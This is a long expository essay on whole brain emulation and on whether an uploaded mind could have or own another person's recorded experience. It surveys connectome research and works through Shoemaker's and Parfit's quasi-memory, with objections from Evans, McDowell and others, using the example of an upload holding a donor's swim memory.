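# Borrowed Memories and Sensory Deprivation in Uploaded Minds: Can Another Person's Recorded Experience Become One's Own?

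## Uploaded minds, recorded experience and the question of ownership

Mind uploading, which neuroscientists usually call whole brain emulation, is a hypothetical procedure. A scanner captures the structure of a person's brain in fine detail, and a computer runs a model built from the scan. If the model works as the brain did, and if a computer can support a mind at all, the result is a mind without a biological body. This mind is called an upload, and the person whose brain was scanned is its source person. No one has uploaded a human being, and no laboratory is close to doing so.

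Much of the philosophical writing on uploaded minds asks whether an upload would be the same person as its source. A narrower problem concerns memory. An upload would start out remembering a childhood that took place in another body. Since its memories would be data on a computer, engineers might add memories from someone else, or feed it a recording of what reached another person's eyes and skin. They might also run it without a camera, a microphone or a simulated body, so everything it knew about how things look and feel would come from such records. Would an upload in that condition have real experience, and would the experience be its own? Philosophers use "experience" to mean a conscious episode, one there is something it is like to undergo, such as tasting coffee or stepping into cold water.

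### From a brain to an upload

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out what an upload would require in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. Drawing on it, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, described a scan detailed enough for software to behave identically to the original brain. They made the strong assumption that the scan would capture the person's memories up to the moment of the procedure. They also assumed that the emulation's own experiences would shape it from then on.

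The roadmap also distinguished emulation from simulation, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopted the distinction. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. Asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent something plausible. A true emulation would either find the trace that the event had left in the brain or report that there was none, so only the emulation has any claim to remember the diarist's childhood.

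A model's behavior does not always show whether it faithfully copies a brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly and released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a brain model of about 140,000 neurons steered the body through a handful of output neurons, while separate controllers trained to imitate a fly's walk moved the legs. About two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that the wiring of a nematode worm could, with training, also make a virtual fly walk. A lifelike gait is therefore weak evidence of a faithful copy. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the model was not a "full blown copy of a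 fly".

Zanichelli and colleagues describe three kinds of work in building an emulation. Researchers record the activity of neurons in the living brain to learn how they behave. To map the brain, they fix the tissue with chemicals after death, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections with an electron microscope. Software then follows each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct the errors. Modellers give every neuron and synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) a rule for how it behaves, and tune the rules until the network's activity matches the recordings. With present methods, the mapping destroys the brain, so the source person would not be alive to meet the upload.

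By late 2026 researchers could run models of a whole fly brain, but had scan-based models of only fragments of larger brains. In September a consortium published the complete connectome, or wiring map, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which contain 166,700 neurons. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). In October Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran a female fly's connectome in a simulated body without any training. It reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, compared with 18% for a network with shuffled connections, which is some evidence that the specific wiring matters. As of late 2025, the largest volume of mouse brain densely mapped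 at the level of synapses was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The simulated mouse cortex that the University of Electro-Communications (2025) announced, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, therefore cannot be a copy of any one mouse's cortex. The largest comparable human map also covers about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. A Stanford project that The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) covered in November will train an AI model on brain imaging from about 100 people, but such imaging does not resolve single neurons. Researchers cited in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* expect a complete mouse map to take another 10 to 15 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*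 estimates that a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

### Memory and the memory trace

Psychologists distinguish semantic memory from episodic memory. Semantic memory is knowledge of facts, such as that lakes are cold in March or that one was born in Leeds. Episodic memory is memory of a particular event, recalled as a scene rather than only known as a fact. Endel Tulving, who introduced the distinction in 1972, later studied a patient known as K.C. After a motorcycle accident, K.C. still knew many facts about his own life but could not recollect a single event in it, so a person can evidently lose episodic memory and keep much of their semantic memory.

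Facts about other people's lives pose no great puzzle for an upload. It could know that Ben swam one morning in nine-degree water, just as anyone who had read Ben's diary could. Episodic memory is harder because it presents the scene from the point of view of someone who was there, so an upload that recalled the swim this way would seem to itself to have been the swimmer.

A memory trace, or engram, is a lasting change in the brain that links an event to its later recall. On the usual account, an experience activates a particular set of neurons, some of the synapses among them grow stronger or weaker, and a later cue, such as a smell or a question, reactivates something like the original pattern. Someone who inspected the altered synapses would not find a picture of the event, because any scene appears only when the network is active.

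Scanning is supposed to carry memories over by copying the brain's connections and their strengths. If a memory trace consists of these, a good enough copy includes the trace, and nobody needs to know which synapses hold which memory. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work on preserving human bodies and brains for possible revival, and who therefore have a stake in this premise. Of the 21 who gave a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neural connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details within cells. The researchers expected such a group to be more optimistic than scientists at large, and one respondent wanted to see experiments in mammals linking preserved connections to preserved memories before being convinced.

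There is also a practical difficulty, because electron microscopy shows where synapses are but captures little of the molecular detail that their strength depends on. Davy Deng, a doctoral student interviewed by the McGovern Institute, argues that a wiring diagram must leave out something that matters, since scientists have the complete diagram for the nematode *C. elegans* and still cannot emulate its brain activity.

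The October fly study gives a small-scale example of a memory trace in a scanned network. In the model, a dopamine signal weakened certain output synapses of the mushroom body, a region that flies use to learn about smells, and the virtual fly began to avoid an odour it had previously approached. The weakened synapses are a memory trace, but that trace formed in the model, and Minnick and colleagues did not recover anything the scanned fly had learned while she was alive. They also had to reduce one class of synapse to 0.15 of the strength read from the scan before the learning applied to one odour more than to others. The fly work has not yet addressed whether a particular memory can survive from a living brain through a scan and into a running model, which is the step uploading most needs.

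### The lake example

Suppose that the technical problems are behind us. Ada never swam in her life. After her death technicians scan her brain and start her upload on a computer, with no sensors and no simulated body. Ben is a donor, meaning a different person whose memories or sensory signals go into the upload. He has swum in a cold lake at least twice. The upload holds:

1. Ada's childhood memories, which came over with the scan.
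2. A memory trace of one of Ben's swims, the cold swim, which technicians copied from his brain into the upload's network.
3. A recording of the signals in Ben's sensory nerves during another swim, the recorded swim. It sits in a file, and technicians can play it into the upload's network at the points where Ada's own sensory nerves once entered her brain.

Because Ada never swam, any memory the upload has of swimming must come from Ben. The upload may well know this, since Ada's memories include the fact that she never learned.

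Ben's recording and his memory trace differ more than they seem to. The recording is a copy of the sensory input his brain received before it produced any experience from it, including a great deal that he never noticed. It does not guarantee that he felt anything, because a patient's sensory nerves go on signalling under a general anaesthetic. The memory trace was formed from the experience itself. It keeps some of what he noticed, coloured by his mood that morning and by everything he already associated with lakes, and each later recollection may have altered it a little.

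### The swim, the record and the recall

"Ben's experience" can mean what he went through in the water, the trace or file that it left behind, or even what happens in the upload when it recalls the swim or receives the recording. Arguments about uploads easily go wrong when people use the phrase in different senses. Someone who means the file may insist that the upload has the experience because it is in storage, while someone who means the swim may reply that the upload cannot have it because the upload was never in the lake.

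Ben had the original experience of both swims, and nothing that technicians did later can change that. A borrowed memory is one that derives from someone else's experience. Whether the upload's memories of Ada's childhood are borrowed depends on one's theory of personal identity. If the upload is Ada, continuing in a new form, then the childhood was its own. If it is a new individual with a copy of her memories, the childhood happened to somebody else, and those memories are borrowed just as much as Ben's are. The practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues were divided over whether emulating a preserved brain would truly revive the person.

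The stored record is not an experience, the upload's or anyone else's. A sleeping man's brain still holds the trace of his wedding, but he does not experience the wedding all night. Whether the record belongs to the upload depends on how it fits in with the rest of the upload's mind. Ada's childhood traces are part of the network that does the upload's thinking, and they affect what it likes and fears even when it recalls none of them. The trace of the cold swim might come to have a similar effect, or it might stay inactive with nothing to cue it. The recording has no such influence until someone plays it, so until then it belongs to the upload about as much as an unwatched film on a shelf belongs to a household's life.

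Recall and replay, on the other hand, happen now and in the upload. Any feeling they involve would be the upload's in at least one sense, because no one else is having it; Ben may be asleep or dead. The disputes are over whether the upload feels anything and what that feeling would amount to. Someone who says of the cold swim, "I remember the water closing over my shoulders," is claiming both that she is recollecting now and that she was the one in the water. In ordinary life these claims go together so reliably that people rarely separate them. The upload, however, could be right that it is recollecting a real swim and wrong that it was the swimmer. Philosophers use the term quasi-memory for a state like memory that leaves open whose experience it was.

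Recall presents the lake as something past. Replay would send signals in where the optic nerve and spinal cord once connected and, if it worked, make it seem to the upload that it was swimming at that moment. A week later, the upload might remember the replay. If it had felt anything during the replay, this would be an ordinary memory of something it had lived through, and it would be mistaken only if it concluded that it had once been in a lake.

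That leaves three questions about Ada's upload. Does it feel anything when it recalls the cold swim or when the recording plays, given that it runs on a computer and has no senses or body? If it does, is that experience the upload's, because the episode occurs in it, or still in some way Ben's, because he swam? And how may the upload regard a swim that it can recall in detail, from the swimmer's point of view, while knowing that Ada never went into the water?

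## The view that one person can remember another's experience

Ada's upload may recall the cold swim in every detail, but most people would deny that it remembers the swim, because the upload was never in the lake. In the ordinary sense of the word, nobody can remember an experience that only someone else had. Several philosophers think this shows little beyond how we use the word "remember". In their view, a person could have a state that works like memory, and gives much the same knowledge, even though the original experience was another person's. They developed this idea, called quasi-memory, to defend a much older theory of personal identity, and it closely fits the upload's situation.

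### Locke's theory and the circularity objection

In 1694 John Locke added a chapter, *Of Identity and Diversity*, to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. It asks what makes someone the same person over time. Locke answered that a person's identity reaches back as far as she can extend her consciousness to earlier thoughts and actions, whether or not she has kept the same body or soul. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body and brought the consciousness of the prince's life with it, that person would be the prince and would be answerable for what the prince had done. Locke wrote that if he were conscious of seeing Noah's flood in the way he was conscious of seeing the Thames overflow the previous winter, he could not doubt that he himself had seen both.

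Taken literally, the theory implies that Ada's upload is the person who swam. The upload is conscious of the swim just as it is conscious of Ada's school days, so whatever connects it to Ada also connects it to Ben. Locke noticed this difficulty. He saw nothing that would make it impossible for one thinking being to represent another's act as its own. He trusted God's goodness to prevent such transfers where reward or punishment depended on them, but an upload has no such assurance from its technicians.

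The most influential objection came from Bishop Joseph Butler, in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736). He wrote that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity", just as knowledge presupposes truth and cannot create it. Suppose Ada seems to remember falling out of an apple tree when she was six, and her cousin has heard the story so often that he seems to remember falling out of it himself. Only Ada genuinely remembers the fall, and the natural explanation is that she was the child who fell. But this explanation uses identity to pick out the genuine memory, so it would be circular to then use genuine memory to explain identity.

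*Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, recounts a story that Thomas Reid added later in the same century. A boy is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, yet the general is not the same person as the boy, which is a contradiction. Reid held that remembering an action gives a man excellent evidence that he did it, but does not make him the man who did it.

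Locke's followers can answer the objection about the general. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) replaced direct memory with overlapping chains of memories. On most days people remember some of what happened the day before, and a series of such links can connect the general to the boy even if he recalls nothing of the orchard. Butler's objection still applies, because each link is still a memory. It also blocks the argument that an upload must be Ada because it remembers her childhood. A sceptic will answer that the upload only seems to remember, since it is not Ada, and neither side has yet given an independent reason for its claim.

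### Memory without the assumption of identity

Sydney Shoemaker's *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970) begins with the rule that produces the circle, which he called the previous awareness condition. Under this condition, a person can remember an event only if that same person experienced it, or knew of it in some other direct way, when it happened. A woman who was nowhere near Dallas in 1963 may say that she remembers Kennedy's assassination, but she remembers hearing the news, not Kennedy being shot. The condition still has defenders, including James Openshaw in *(In defence of) preservationism and the previous awareness condition*.

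The previous awareness condition might hold only because we refuse to use the word "remember" of anyone who was not there. To find out whether there was a deeper reason, Shoemaker described quasi-memory, a kind of knowledge that is like memory but doesn't require the same person to have been aware of the event. Someone has a quasi-memory when his present state of mind corresponds to the awareness that somebody had of the event at the time, and he has not worked out what happened from diaries, photographs or other present evidence. Quasi-memory therefore has to meet only a weaker previous awareness condition, that someone was aware of the event. Ordinary memories meet this condition too, so every memory is also a quasi-memory, but it remains an open question whether there could be quasi-memories that are not memories.

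The perspective of a quasi-memory depends on whose awareness it corresponds to. The upload's trace of the cold swim comes from Ben, who swam, so the upload quasi-remembers the swim "from the inside", with the reach of the arms and the cold at the neck. If technicians had taken the trace from a woman walking her dog along the shore, the upload would quasi-remember the same swim "from the outside", as a head moving across grey water. In ordinary memory, an action remembered from the inside is always one's own, but in quasi-memory it may be someone else's.

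Philosophers call the missing guarantee immunity to error through misidentification. Shoemaker explained it by comparing two reports. Suppose a man says from memory, "John shouted that Johnson should be impeached." His memory of the scene could be perfect and the report still false if the person who shouted was John's double. Suppose he instead says from memory, "I shouted that Johnson should be impeached." He could be misremembering, and perhaps nobody shouted, but he cannot remember the shouting fully and accurately from the shouter's point of view and be wrong only about whether he was the shouter.

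Some first-person memories lack this immunity. A man who remembers seeing a face redden in a mirror, and says "I blushed", may have been looking at his twin. He can mistake someone else for himself in memory if the way he knew at the time allowed that mistake, but not otherwise. When he feels a pain, for example, he cannot mistake someone else for himself, so he cannot make that mistake when he later remembers the pain.

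Quasi-memory breaks this connection between past and present. When Ben felt the cold, he could not have been mistaken about who was feeling it. The upload can quasi-remember the same cold with complete accuracy and still be wrong when it says "I was cold." Once an upload knows that some of its apparent past may come from donors, it can also doubt memories that nobody has tampered with. It can remember falling out of the apple tree and still wonder who fell, because the remembered scene may not show who it was.

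### The stone on the hill

Shoemaker next asked how much anyone could learn from quasi-memory. He first considered a version in which an apparent memory only has to match somebody's past awareness and need not be caused by it. He concluded that this version would give almost no knowledge of the past.

A person who only quasi-remembered events could not locate them. Suppose that a man remembers an explosion in a New York street. For all anyone can prove, an exact duplicate of New York exists in some remote galaxy. We can ignore the duplicate because the man must have been present at whatever he remembers, and we know that he has never been near another New York. The explosion must have happened somewhere he has been, during his lifetime. If he only quasi-remembers it, he need not have been there, so his life story no longer limits where or when it happened. He can say only that an event of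 this kind happened at some time to things of a certain kind. He cannot say where, or even that two of his quasi-memories concern the same city.

A quasi-memory of a single event can also combine the actions of different people. If a woman does something while she quasi-remembers, from the inside, what a stranger did a moment earlier, her state of mind includes both actions, one following the other. A third person who later has a quasi-memory that matches her state of mind will quasi-remember one continuous sequence, although the stranger did the first part and the woman did the second.

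The same can happen with things that people merely see. A man quasi-remembers a stone rolling from the top of a hill to the middle, and then from the middle to the bottom. If this were an accurate memory, one observer would have watched both halves and could be sure that there was one stone and one hill. But an equally accurate quasi-memory could combine what one person saw of a stone rolling down the top half of a hill in Wales with what another saw of a different stone rolling down the bottom half of a hill in Peru. It could be accurate even if no stone had ever rolled all the way down any hill. Any event that takes time can be divided like this, so this sort of quasi-memory never establishes that the event it seems to present took place.

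An upload could be in much the same position. If engineers invented a memory of a swim, and it happened to match a swim somebody once took, the upload would have a quasi-memory in this thin sense but would learn nothing from it, because the match would be luck.

### What the causal link restores

Shoemaker then added that somebody's past awareness must have caused the present state in an appropriate way, a requirement he also thought part of ordinary memory. If causes work along continuous paths through space and time, anyone who can follow the path back will reach a particular observer at a particular place and date. For the cold swim, the path runs from the network through the copying equipment to Ben's brain and the lake. If technicians had joined Ben's first minute in the water to another donor's last, a full history of the trace would show two paths, and the upload could discover that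 nobody had taken the swim it seemed to recall.

Some causal paths are plainly of the wrong kind. If you tell a friend about an event, forget it completely, and later hear about it from the friend, your original experience helped cause what you now know, but you do not remember the event. Shoemaker offered no general definition of the right kind of path, which he thought easier to recognise in particular cases than to define. He asked only that it resemble the path in ordinary memory as closely as it can while sometimes linking two people. This leaves it somewhat uncertain whether a path through a scanner and a computer would qualify.

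Given the causal link, an experience that someone quasi-remembers from the inside can belong to someone else only if causal paths have branched or merged. Shoemaker presumed that this never actually happens, so that we also remember everything we quasi-remember, but he imagined worlds in which it does. People might split like amoebas, with both offshoots recalling the original person's life. In the case closest to the upload's, blood stores memories, and a patient who receives a transfusion sometimes acquires a few of the donor's, from the inside. Shoemaker thought nobody would conclude that the patient had become a different person, or that the donor had not done the things the patient now recalls.

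Ben's swim is a tributary to the upload in the same way, and Ada's life is the main stream. Shoemaker held that a person's own memories must outnumber those from any one tributary, because otherwise the tributary would be the main stream. If technicians copied more of Ben's past into the upload than it held of Ada's, there would be little reason to treat the swim as the addition and the apple tree as the upload's own.

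The upload therefore keeps a weaker form of the access people ordinarily have to their own pasts. Unless it has evidence to the contrary, it may presume that it did what it quasi-remembers doing from the inside, because it is more likely to have done it than any other particular person is. Ada never learned to swim, so the upload has evidence that the swim was someone else's. It has no such evidence about the apple tree, beyond the general doubt about whether an upload is the same person as its source.

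This version of quasi-memory also gave Shoemaker a reply to Butler, who thought that any argument from memory to identity had to assume identity as a premise. Shoemaker imagined surgeons putting Brown's brain into Robinson's skull. The survivor, whom he called Brownson, wakes up and describes Brown's life. The match between his reports and Brown's life is weak evidence by itself. But given what we know about brains, if Brown's life had gone differently, Brownson would now seem to remember something different. This establishes that Brownson quasi-remembers Brown's life, without assuming that he is Brown. If the causal path has not branched, meaning that nobody else's memories derive from that life in the same way, we may then conclude that Brownson is Brown.

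Similar reasoning partly applies to Ada's upload. If she had fallen off a wall instead of out of a tree, the scan would have been different, and so would the upload's recollection. The upload therefore quasi-remembers the fall whether or not it is Ada. It is harder to conclude that the upload is Ada. That conclusion requires scanning and emulation to count as the right kind of path, and it fails if technicians start two uploads from the same scan, because both would quasi-remember the fall and two separate minds cannot both be Ada.

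Shoemaker suggested that quasi-memory with a causal link may be memory. Since causal paths do not branch in real life, people have never needed to decide whether "remember" requires the same person or only the right causal history. He suspected that ordinary usage might leave the matter open, and he found it natural to say that both offshoots of a divided person remember what the original did. If the right causal history is enough, Ada's upload remembers Ben's swim from the inside. It would still mislead people if it said "I remember swimming", because that implies that it swam.

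### Parfit's definition and Jane's memories of Venice

Parfit turned the causal version into a definition with three clauses. Someone has an accurate quasi-memory of a past experience if:

1. she seems to remember having the experience;
2. someone did have it; and
3. her apparent memory depends causally on that experience, in the right kind of way.

He illustrated it with a woman called Jane, who lets surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. When she wakes, she seems to remember crossing a marble square, hearing pigeons and gulls, and looking over green water at a white church against a thundercloud. She recognises the church from photographs as San Giorgio in Venice. She has never been to Italy, but Paul often goes there. She also seems to remember lightning that forked and struck both the church's bell-tower and the red funnel of a passing tug. Paul remembers this too,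 and has kept the local newspaper that reported it.

Parfit thought that Jane should not dismiss her apparent memories as delusions. She can conclude that the lightning struck, that Paul saw it, and that it looked to him as she now seems to remember it, but not that she herself has been to Venice. She knows, from the inside, part of what it was like to be Paul that day.

To get this far, Jane must know roughly where her apparent memories came from, which people with ordinary memories do not need to know. She uses this knowledge only to infer whose experience it was, so she does not seem to break Shoemaker's rule against inference from present evidence. How the lightning looked comes to her as a remembered scene, which the newspaper could not have given her. Similarly, the upload needs the technicians' records to learn that the swimmer was Ben, but not to learn what the scene in the water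 was like.

One might object that Jane's apparent memory is partly false, since she seems to remember *herself* seeing the lightning. Parfit granted that the scene comes to her in the first person, but denied that she must therefore believe she was the one who saw it. People ordinarily assume that their apparent memories, unless they are delusions, are of their own experiences. Parfit regarded this assumption as a separable belief, which someone who received other people's traces would no longer form automatically. If Jane seems to remember shaving a beard and seeing Paul's face in the mirror, she will know at once that the memory is Paul's. If she vividly seems to remember hearing a tune, she may never find out whether she or Paul heard it. Klein and Nichols, in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, describe a patient who recalled his own past accurately but without the feeling that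 the memories were his, and some philosophers see this as a real example of the separation.

The case of Jane shows that the three clauses are consistent and that a sensible person could apply them, but it is much weaker evidence that a transplanted memory would be accurate. Parfit simply assumed that surgeons could copy a trace and that the scene would reach Jane as it had looked to Paul. Jane can confirm the lightning from the newspaper and confirm with Paul that he saw it, but neither check shows that the sky in her mind resembles the sky in his. Marya Schechtman and other critics make this objection, arguing that a memory's content depends on the rest of the person's life.

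Parfit said little about what counts as the "right kind of way". His example of a wrong cause is a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall. Years later, the climber seems to remember hearing his companion shout just before he fell, and the companion did shout. But people do not retain the last moments before such a blow, and the climber has the apparent memory only because his companion later told him about the shout. Richard Lee's *q-Memory (Parfit)* quotes an earlier definition by Parfit, which required the apparent memory to depend on the experience in the same way as a memory does. Read strictly, that might exclude a surgically implanted trace. The later wording is less restrictive, and Jane would make no sense as an example if copying a trace were the wrong kind of cause.

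With this definition Parfit could answer Butler much as Shoemaker had. On his account, a dense overlap of quasi-memories partly unites a life. He counted the connection as strong if the number of direct links over each day is at least half the number in almost any actual life. Jane receives only a few of Paul's memories of Venice, which is far too few to make her Paul, just as the memory of one swim is too little to make Ada's upload Ben.

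### Roache's defence

According to Rebecca Roache's *A Defence of Quasi-Memory* (2006), if I have a quasi-memory of doing something, I can infer that somebody did it, but not that I did. Whether that person was me depends on what personal identity consists in. Quasi-memory therefore separates the concept of memory from that of identity.

This distinction is useful for uploads because people can agree that somebody had a remembered experience while disagreeing about whether that person was the upload. The upload may infer that somebody fell out of an apple tree and that somebody swam in a cold lake. Philosophers who think that a person survives uploading will add that the upload was the child in the tree, while those who think that the upload is a new individual will deny this. Neither group has to say that the upload was the swimmer, or settle their dispute before treating both recollections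 as sources of knowledge about the past.

John McDowell, Quassim Cassam and David Wiggins objected that one cannot form the idea of quasi-memory by taking memory and removing the belief that the experience was one's own, because the result is parasitic on memory and cannot replace it. Roache summarises her answer in a later paper, *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*. She accepts that the objection applies to quasi-memory as Parfit introduced it, but argues that he needs only a weaker and more plausible notion to support his main conclusion, that identity is not what matters in survival. Christopher Buford (2009), in *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory*, rejects McDowell's criticism by distinguishing two types of immunity to error through misidentification. Sven Bernecker, in *Further thoughts on memory*, takes the possibility that a person might divide to suggest that one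 can quasi-remember someone else's experiences.

A modest notion may also be enough for Ada's upload, which wants to know whether it can learn about Ben's swim by recalling it. For that purpose, the recollection only has to be an apparent memory that somebody's experience reliably caused. It does not have to be exactly like an ordinary memory with one belief removed.

### The three clauses and the lake

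If an upload can seem to remember things, its recollection of falling out of the apple tree meets the first clause, and Ada's fall meets the second. Whether the third is met depends on how strictly one reads "the right kind of way". Parfit distinguished three standards for the cause of psychological continuity: the normal cause, any reliable cause, or any cause. The normal cause of memory includes the continued existence of the brain, and the scan destroyed Ada's brain. A good scan would still be a reliable cause, and anyone who accepts Jane's surgery has already dropped the requirement of a normal cause. The childhood recollections are therefore quasi-memories. Whether they are also memories in the strict sense depends on whether the upload is Ada.

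The cold swim is Jane's case again, with a computer in place of her brain. If the copied trace works, the upload seems to remember a swim that Ben did take, and the recollection depends on his experience through a copy of the trace it left. The choice between the strict standard and the looser ones hardly affects the question of ownership, since nobody supposes that the upload is Ben. But the upload lacks Jane's means of checking. Paul could tell her that he remembered the lightning, whereas Ben may be dead, and newspapers are unlikely to have reported his morning swim. An upload that didn't know about the copying and had lost the fact that Ada never swam would reasonably conclude that it had once been in the lake. That conclusion would be false even though the quasi-memory was accurate, which is the error through misidentification that ordinary memory rules out.

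The recorded swim does not fit the definition because it fails the first clause, which requires an apparent memory. A stored file does not give the upload one, and a replay, if it feels like anything, feels like swimming now rather than like remembering a swim. The second clause is met, provided that Ben was awake.

The third clause fails for a more basic reason. The signals in Ben's sensory nerves caused both his experience and the file, but the experience did not cause the file. Shoemaker's reasoning about Brownson provides a test. If the same signals had reached Ben's brain while he was preoccupied with a quarrel with his brother, his experience and his memory of it would have been different, but the recording would have been the same. Ben's experience did affect the file indirectly, because what he felt affected what he did. If the cold alarmed him and he turned back early, the later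 part of the file contains the signals of a man turning back, but not his alarm.

The recording differs from perception, although the comparison may seem more natural. Parfit described an artificial eye that sends electrical patterns through the optic nerve, and argued that what its wearer has is as good as seeing, even if we decline to call it that. The artificial eye is as good as a natural one because its patterns depend on what is in front of the wearer at the time. Technicians feed the recording in at much the same place, but the lake it recorded is not in front of the upload. The upload also does not use the recording as a historian uses a photograph, since it does not study the signals and draw conclusions from them.

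The upload's later memory of the replay can meet all three clauses, but the experience it depends on is the upload's own. The earlier causes run back through the file to Ben's nerves and the water, and they don't include anything Ben felt. Technicians could instead have floated an anaesthetised donor across the lake and recorded his nerves. The upload might then remember a cold, vivid swim that no one had experienced until the file was played.

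## The view that a memory cannot be separated from the person who lived it

Parfit thought that Jane could drop the belief that she had been to Venice and keep the rest of what she seemed to remember. Several philosophers disagree. Some hold that a person who remembers something from the inside always learns, or seems to learn, about herself. Jane's apparent memory would then misrepresent her own past rather than correctly represent Paul's. Others hold that a memory takes much of its content from the rest of the person's life, so surgeons could not move it to another mind without changing it. If either group is right, a copy of Ben's trace gives Ada's upload much less than a memory of Ben's swim.

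### Evans on remembering that "someone" was there

The philosopher Andy Hamilton once had a temporary job selling suitcases at Barkers, a London department store. In the introduction to *The Self in Question*, Hamilton (2013) imagines coming to doubt his memory of the job. He could not sensibly say that he distinctly remembers suitcases being sold and is only unsure whether he was selling them. But suppose he knew about the job only because a friend recalled seeing him behind the counter. If she then became unsure whom she had seen, he could conclude that somebody had sold suitcases and ask whether it was him.

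Gareth Evans used this feature of memory against Shoemaker in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* explains that a judgement depends on an identification if it results from knowing both that *b* is F and that *a* is *b*. Evans held that judgements from memory do not have these two parts. Ada did not first learn that someone had fallen out of the apple tree and then work out that it was her. If she lost confidence that she had fallen, her memory would give her no grounds for the weaker claim that somebody fell. Insisting on that claim would be "a shot in the dark", a phrase of Evans's that Morgan takes up in *Memory without identity*.

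Shoemaker had shown that quasi-memory can be defined without contradiction. Evans replied that a definition cannot settle how things seem to the person who has the state, and he drew a parallel with sight. Someone could be said to quasi-see a tree if he seems to see one and the cause is a real tree, wherever and whenever it stood. A man could then quasi-see an oak that fell a century ago, but it would still look to him as though an oak were in front of him now. Similarly, Ben's trace may cause the upload to seem to remember swimming, but it will seem to the upload that it was the one who swam. Evans concluded that such a faculty would produce systematic illusions about one's own past.

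The parallel is persuasive for people who grew up as we did. But suppose there were a people whose children, as they learned to talk, could report events from their parents' early lives as readily as from their own. If a girl said "I kept goats" when only her mother had, the adults would correct her, and she would learn wording that didn't imply she had kept them herself. It would be hard to convince these people that each such recollection represented the person recalling it as the one who kept the goats. Similarly, we can picture the view from a scaffold without picturing ourselves as the condemned man. Perhaps, then, whether a recollection seems to be about oneself depends partly on the beliefs it tends to produce and not only on the remembered scene.

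This reply works less well for Ada's upload than for the goat-keepers' children, because Ada had always said "I" of whatever she remembered from the inside, and the upload has inherited the habit. Evans's description probably fits the upload's first recollection of the swim, even if it would not fit uploads that had exchanged memories from the beginning.

### Transferred memory as a defective kind of memory

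John McDowell, who edited Evans's book, and David Wiggins drew the broader conclusion that ordinary memory, through which people know their own pasts, sets the standard for anything that resembles it. In their view, we can make sense of a transferred memory only as ordinary memory gone wrong. An upload that knows about the copying can still learn from such a memory by correcting "I swam" to "Ben swam", just as a woman who knows that her kitchen clock is twenty minutes fast can tell the time by it. But nobody would explain what a clock is by starting with fast ones, and McDowell and Wiggins think that Shoemaker and Parfit make a similar mistake when they treat memory as one kind of quasi-memory.

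McDowell's deeper reason was that he doubted we can conceive of thinking "as a subjectless occurrence, like a state of the weather" (quoted in Parfit, 1999, *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*). If every experience by its nature belongs to someone, we cannot start with experiences, link them by quasi-memory, and only then introduce the person who has them.

Parfit agreed that people learn about ordinary memory first and understand quasi-memory through it. He did not think this mattered, because he was trying to say what a person's existence consists in, not to analyse the word "person". A nation's existence, for example, consists in a group of people interacting in certain ways on some territory, even though most claims about nations do not mean the same as any claims about individuals. To answer McDowell's deeper objection, Parfit imagined beings who are like us except that they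 have no concept of a thinker or an agent. They know about bodies and the thoughts and acts connected with each body, but they regard experiences as things that occur, not as things that anyone has. If their way of thinking is coherent and no worse than ours, we could teach them what a person is by starting from what they already understand.

It is hard to be confident that such beings are possible, but their possibility does not affect whether the upload can learn anything from Ben's trace.

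### Two kinds of immunity

Buford's reply to McDowell uses a distinction between two kinds of immunity that he took from Annalisa Coliva. Morgan, who rejects the way Coliva applies it to memory, explains that it depends on separating a judgement's grounds from its background presuppositions. The grounds are what a person reasons from, or would mention if challenged. She may never think about the presuppositions, but she could not rationally keep the judgement if she came to doubt them. Crispin Wright gives the example of a man who looks out of the window and judges that there is a jay in the crab apple tree. He does not reason from the premise that his eyes are working, or that nobody has painted a jay on the glass, but he would have to withdraw his judgement if he doubted either.

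According to Coliva, a judgement from memory presupposes that I am the person from whose past the impression comes. On this account, Evans was right that people do not reason from an identity when they remember, and Shoemaker was also right, because the identity is still presupposed and could be false. Memory is therefore immune only *de facto*, which means that the error does not occur in the actual world but would occur in a world with memory surgery. A judgement such as "I am in pain" is *logically* immune, because no possible surgery could make a person right about the pain and wrong only about whose it was. Someone who accepts this distinction can accept Evans and McDowell's description of ordinary remembering and still maintain that the upload misidentifies the swimmer.

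Morgan thinks Coliva's test finds hidden identities everywhere. Suppose a stranger presses a button whenever she is in pain, and the button gives a man an itch, which he mistakes for a pain. If he learned about the button, he would take back "I am in pain". Yet nobody would say he had correctly detected a pain and was wrong only about whose it was. Morgan sees no reason to describe Shoemaker's transplants differently.

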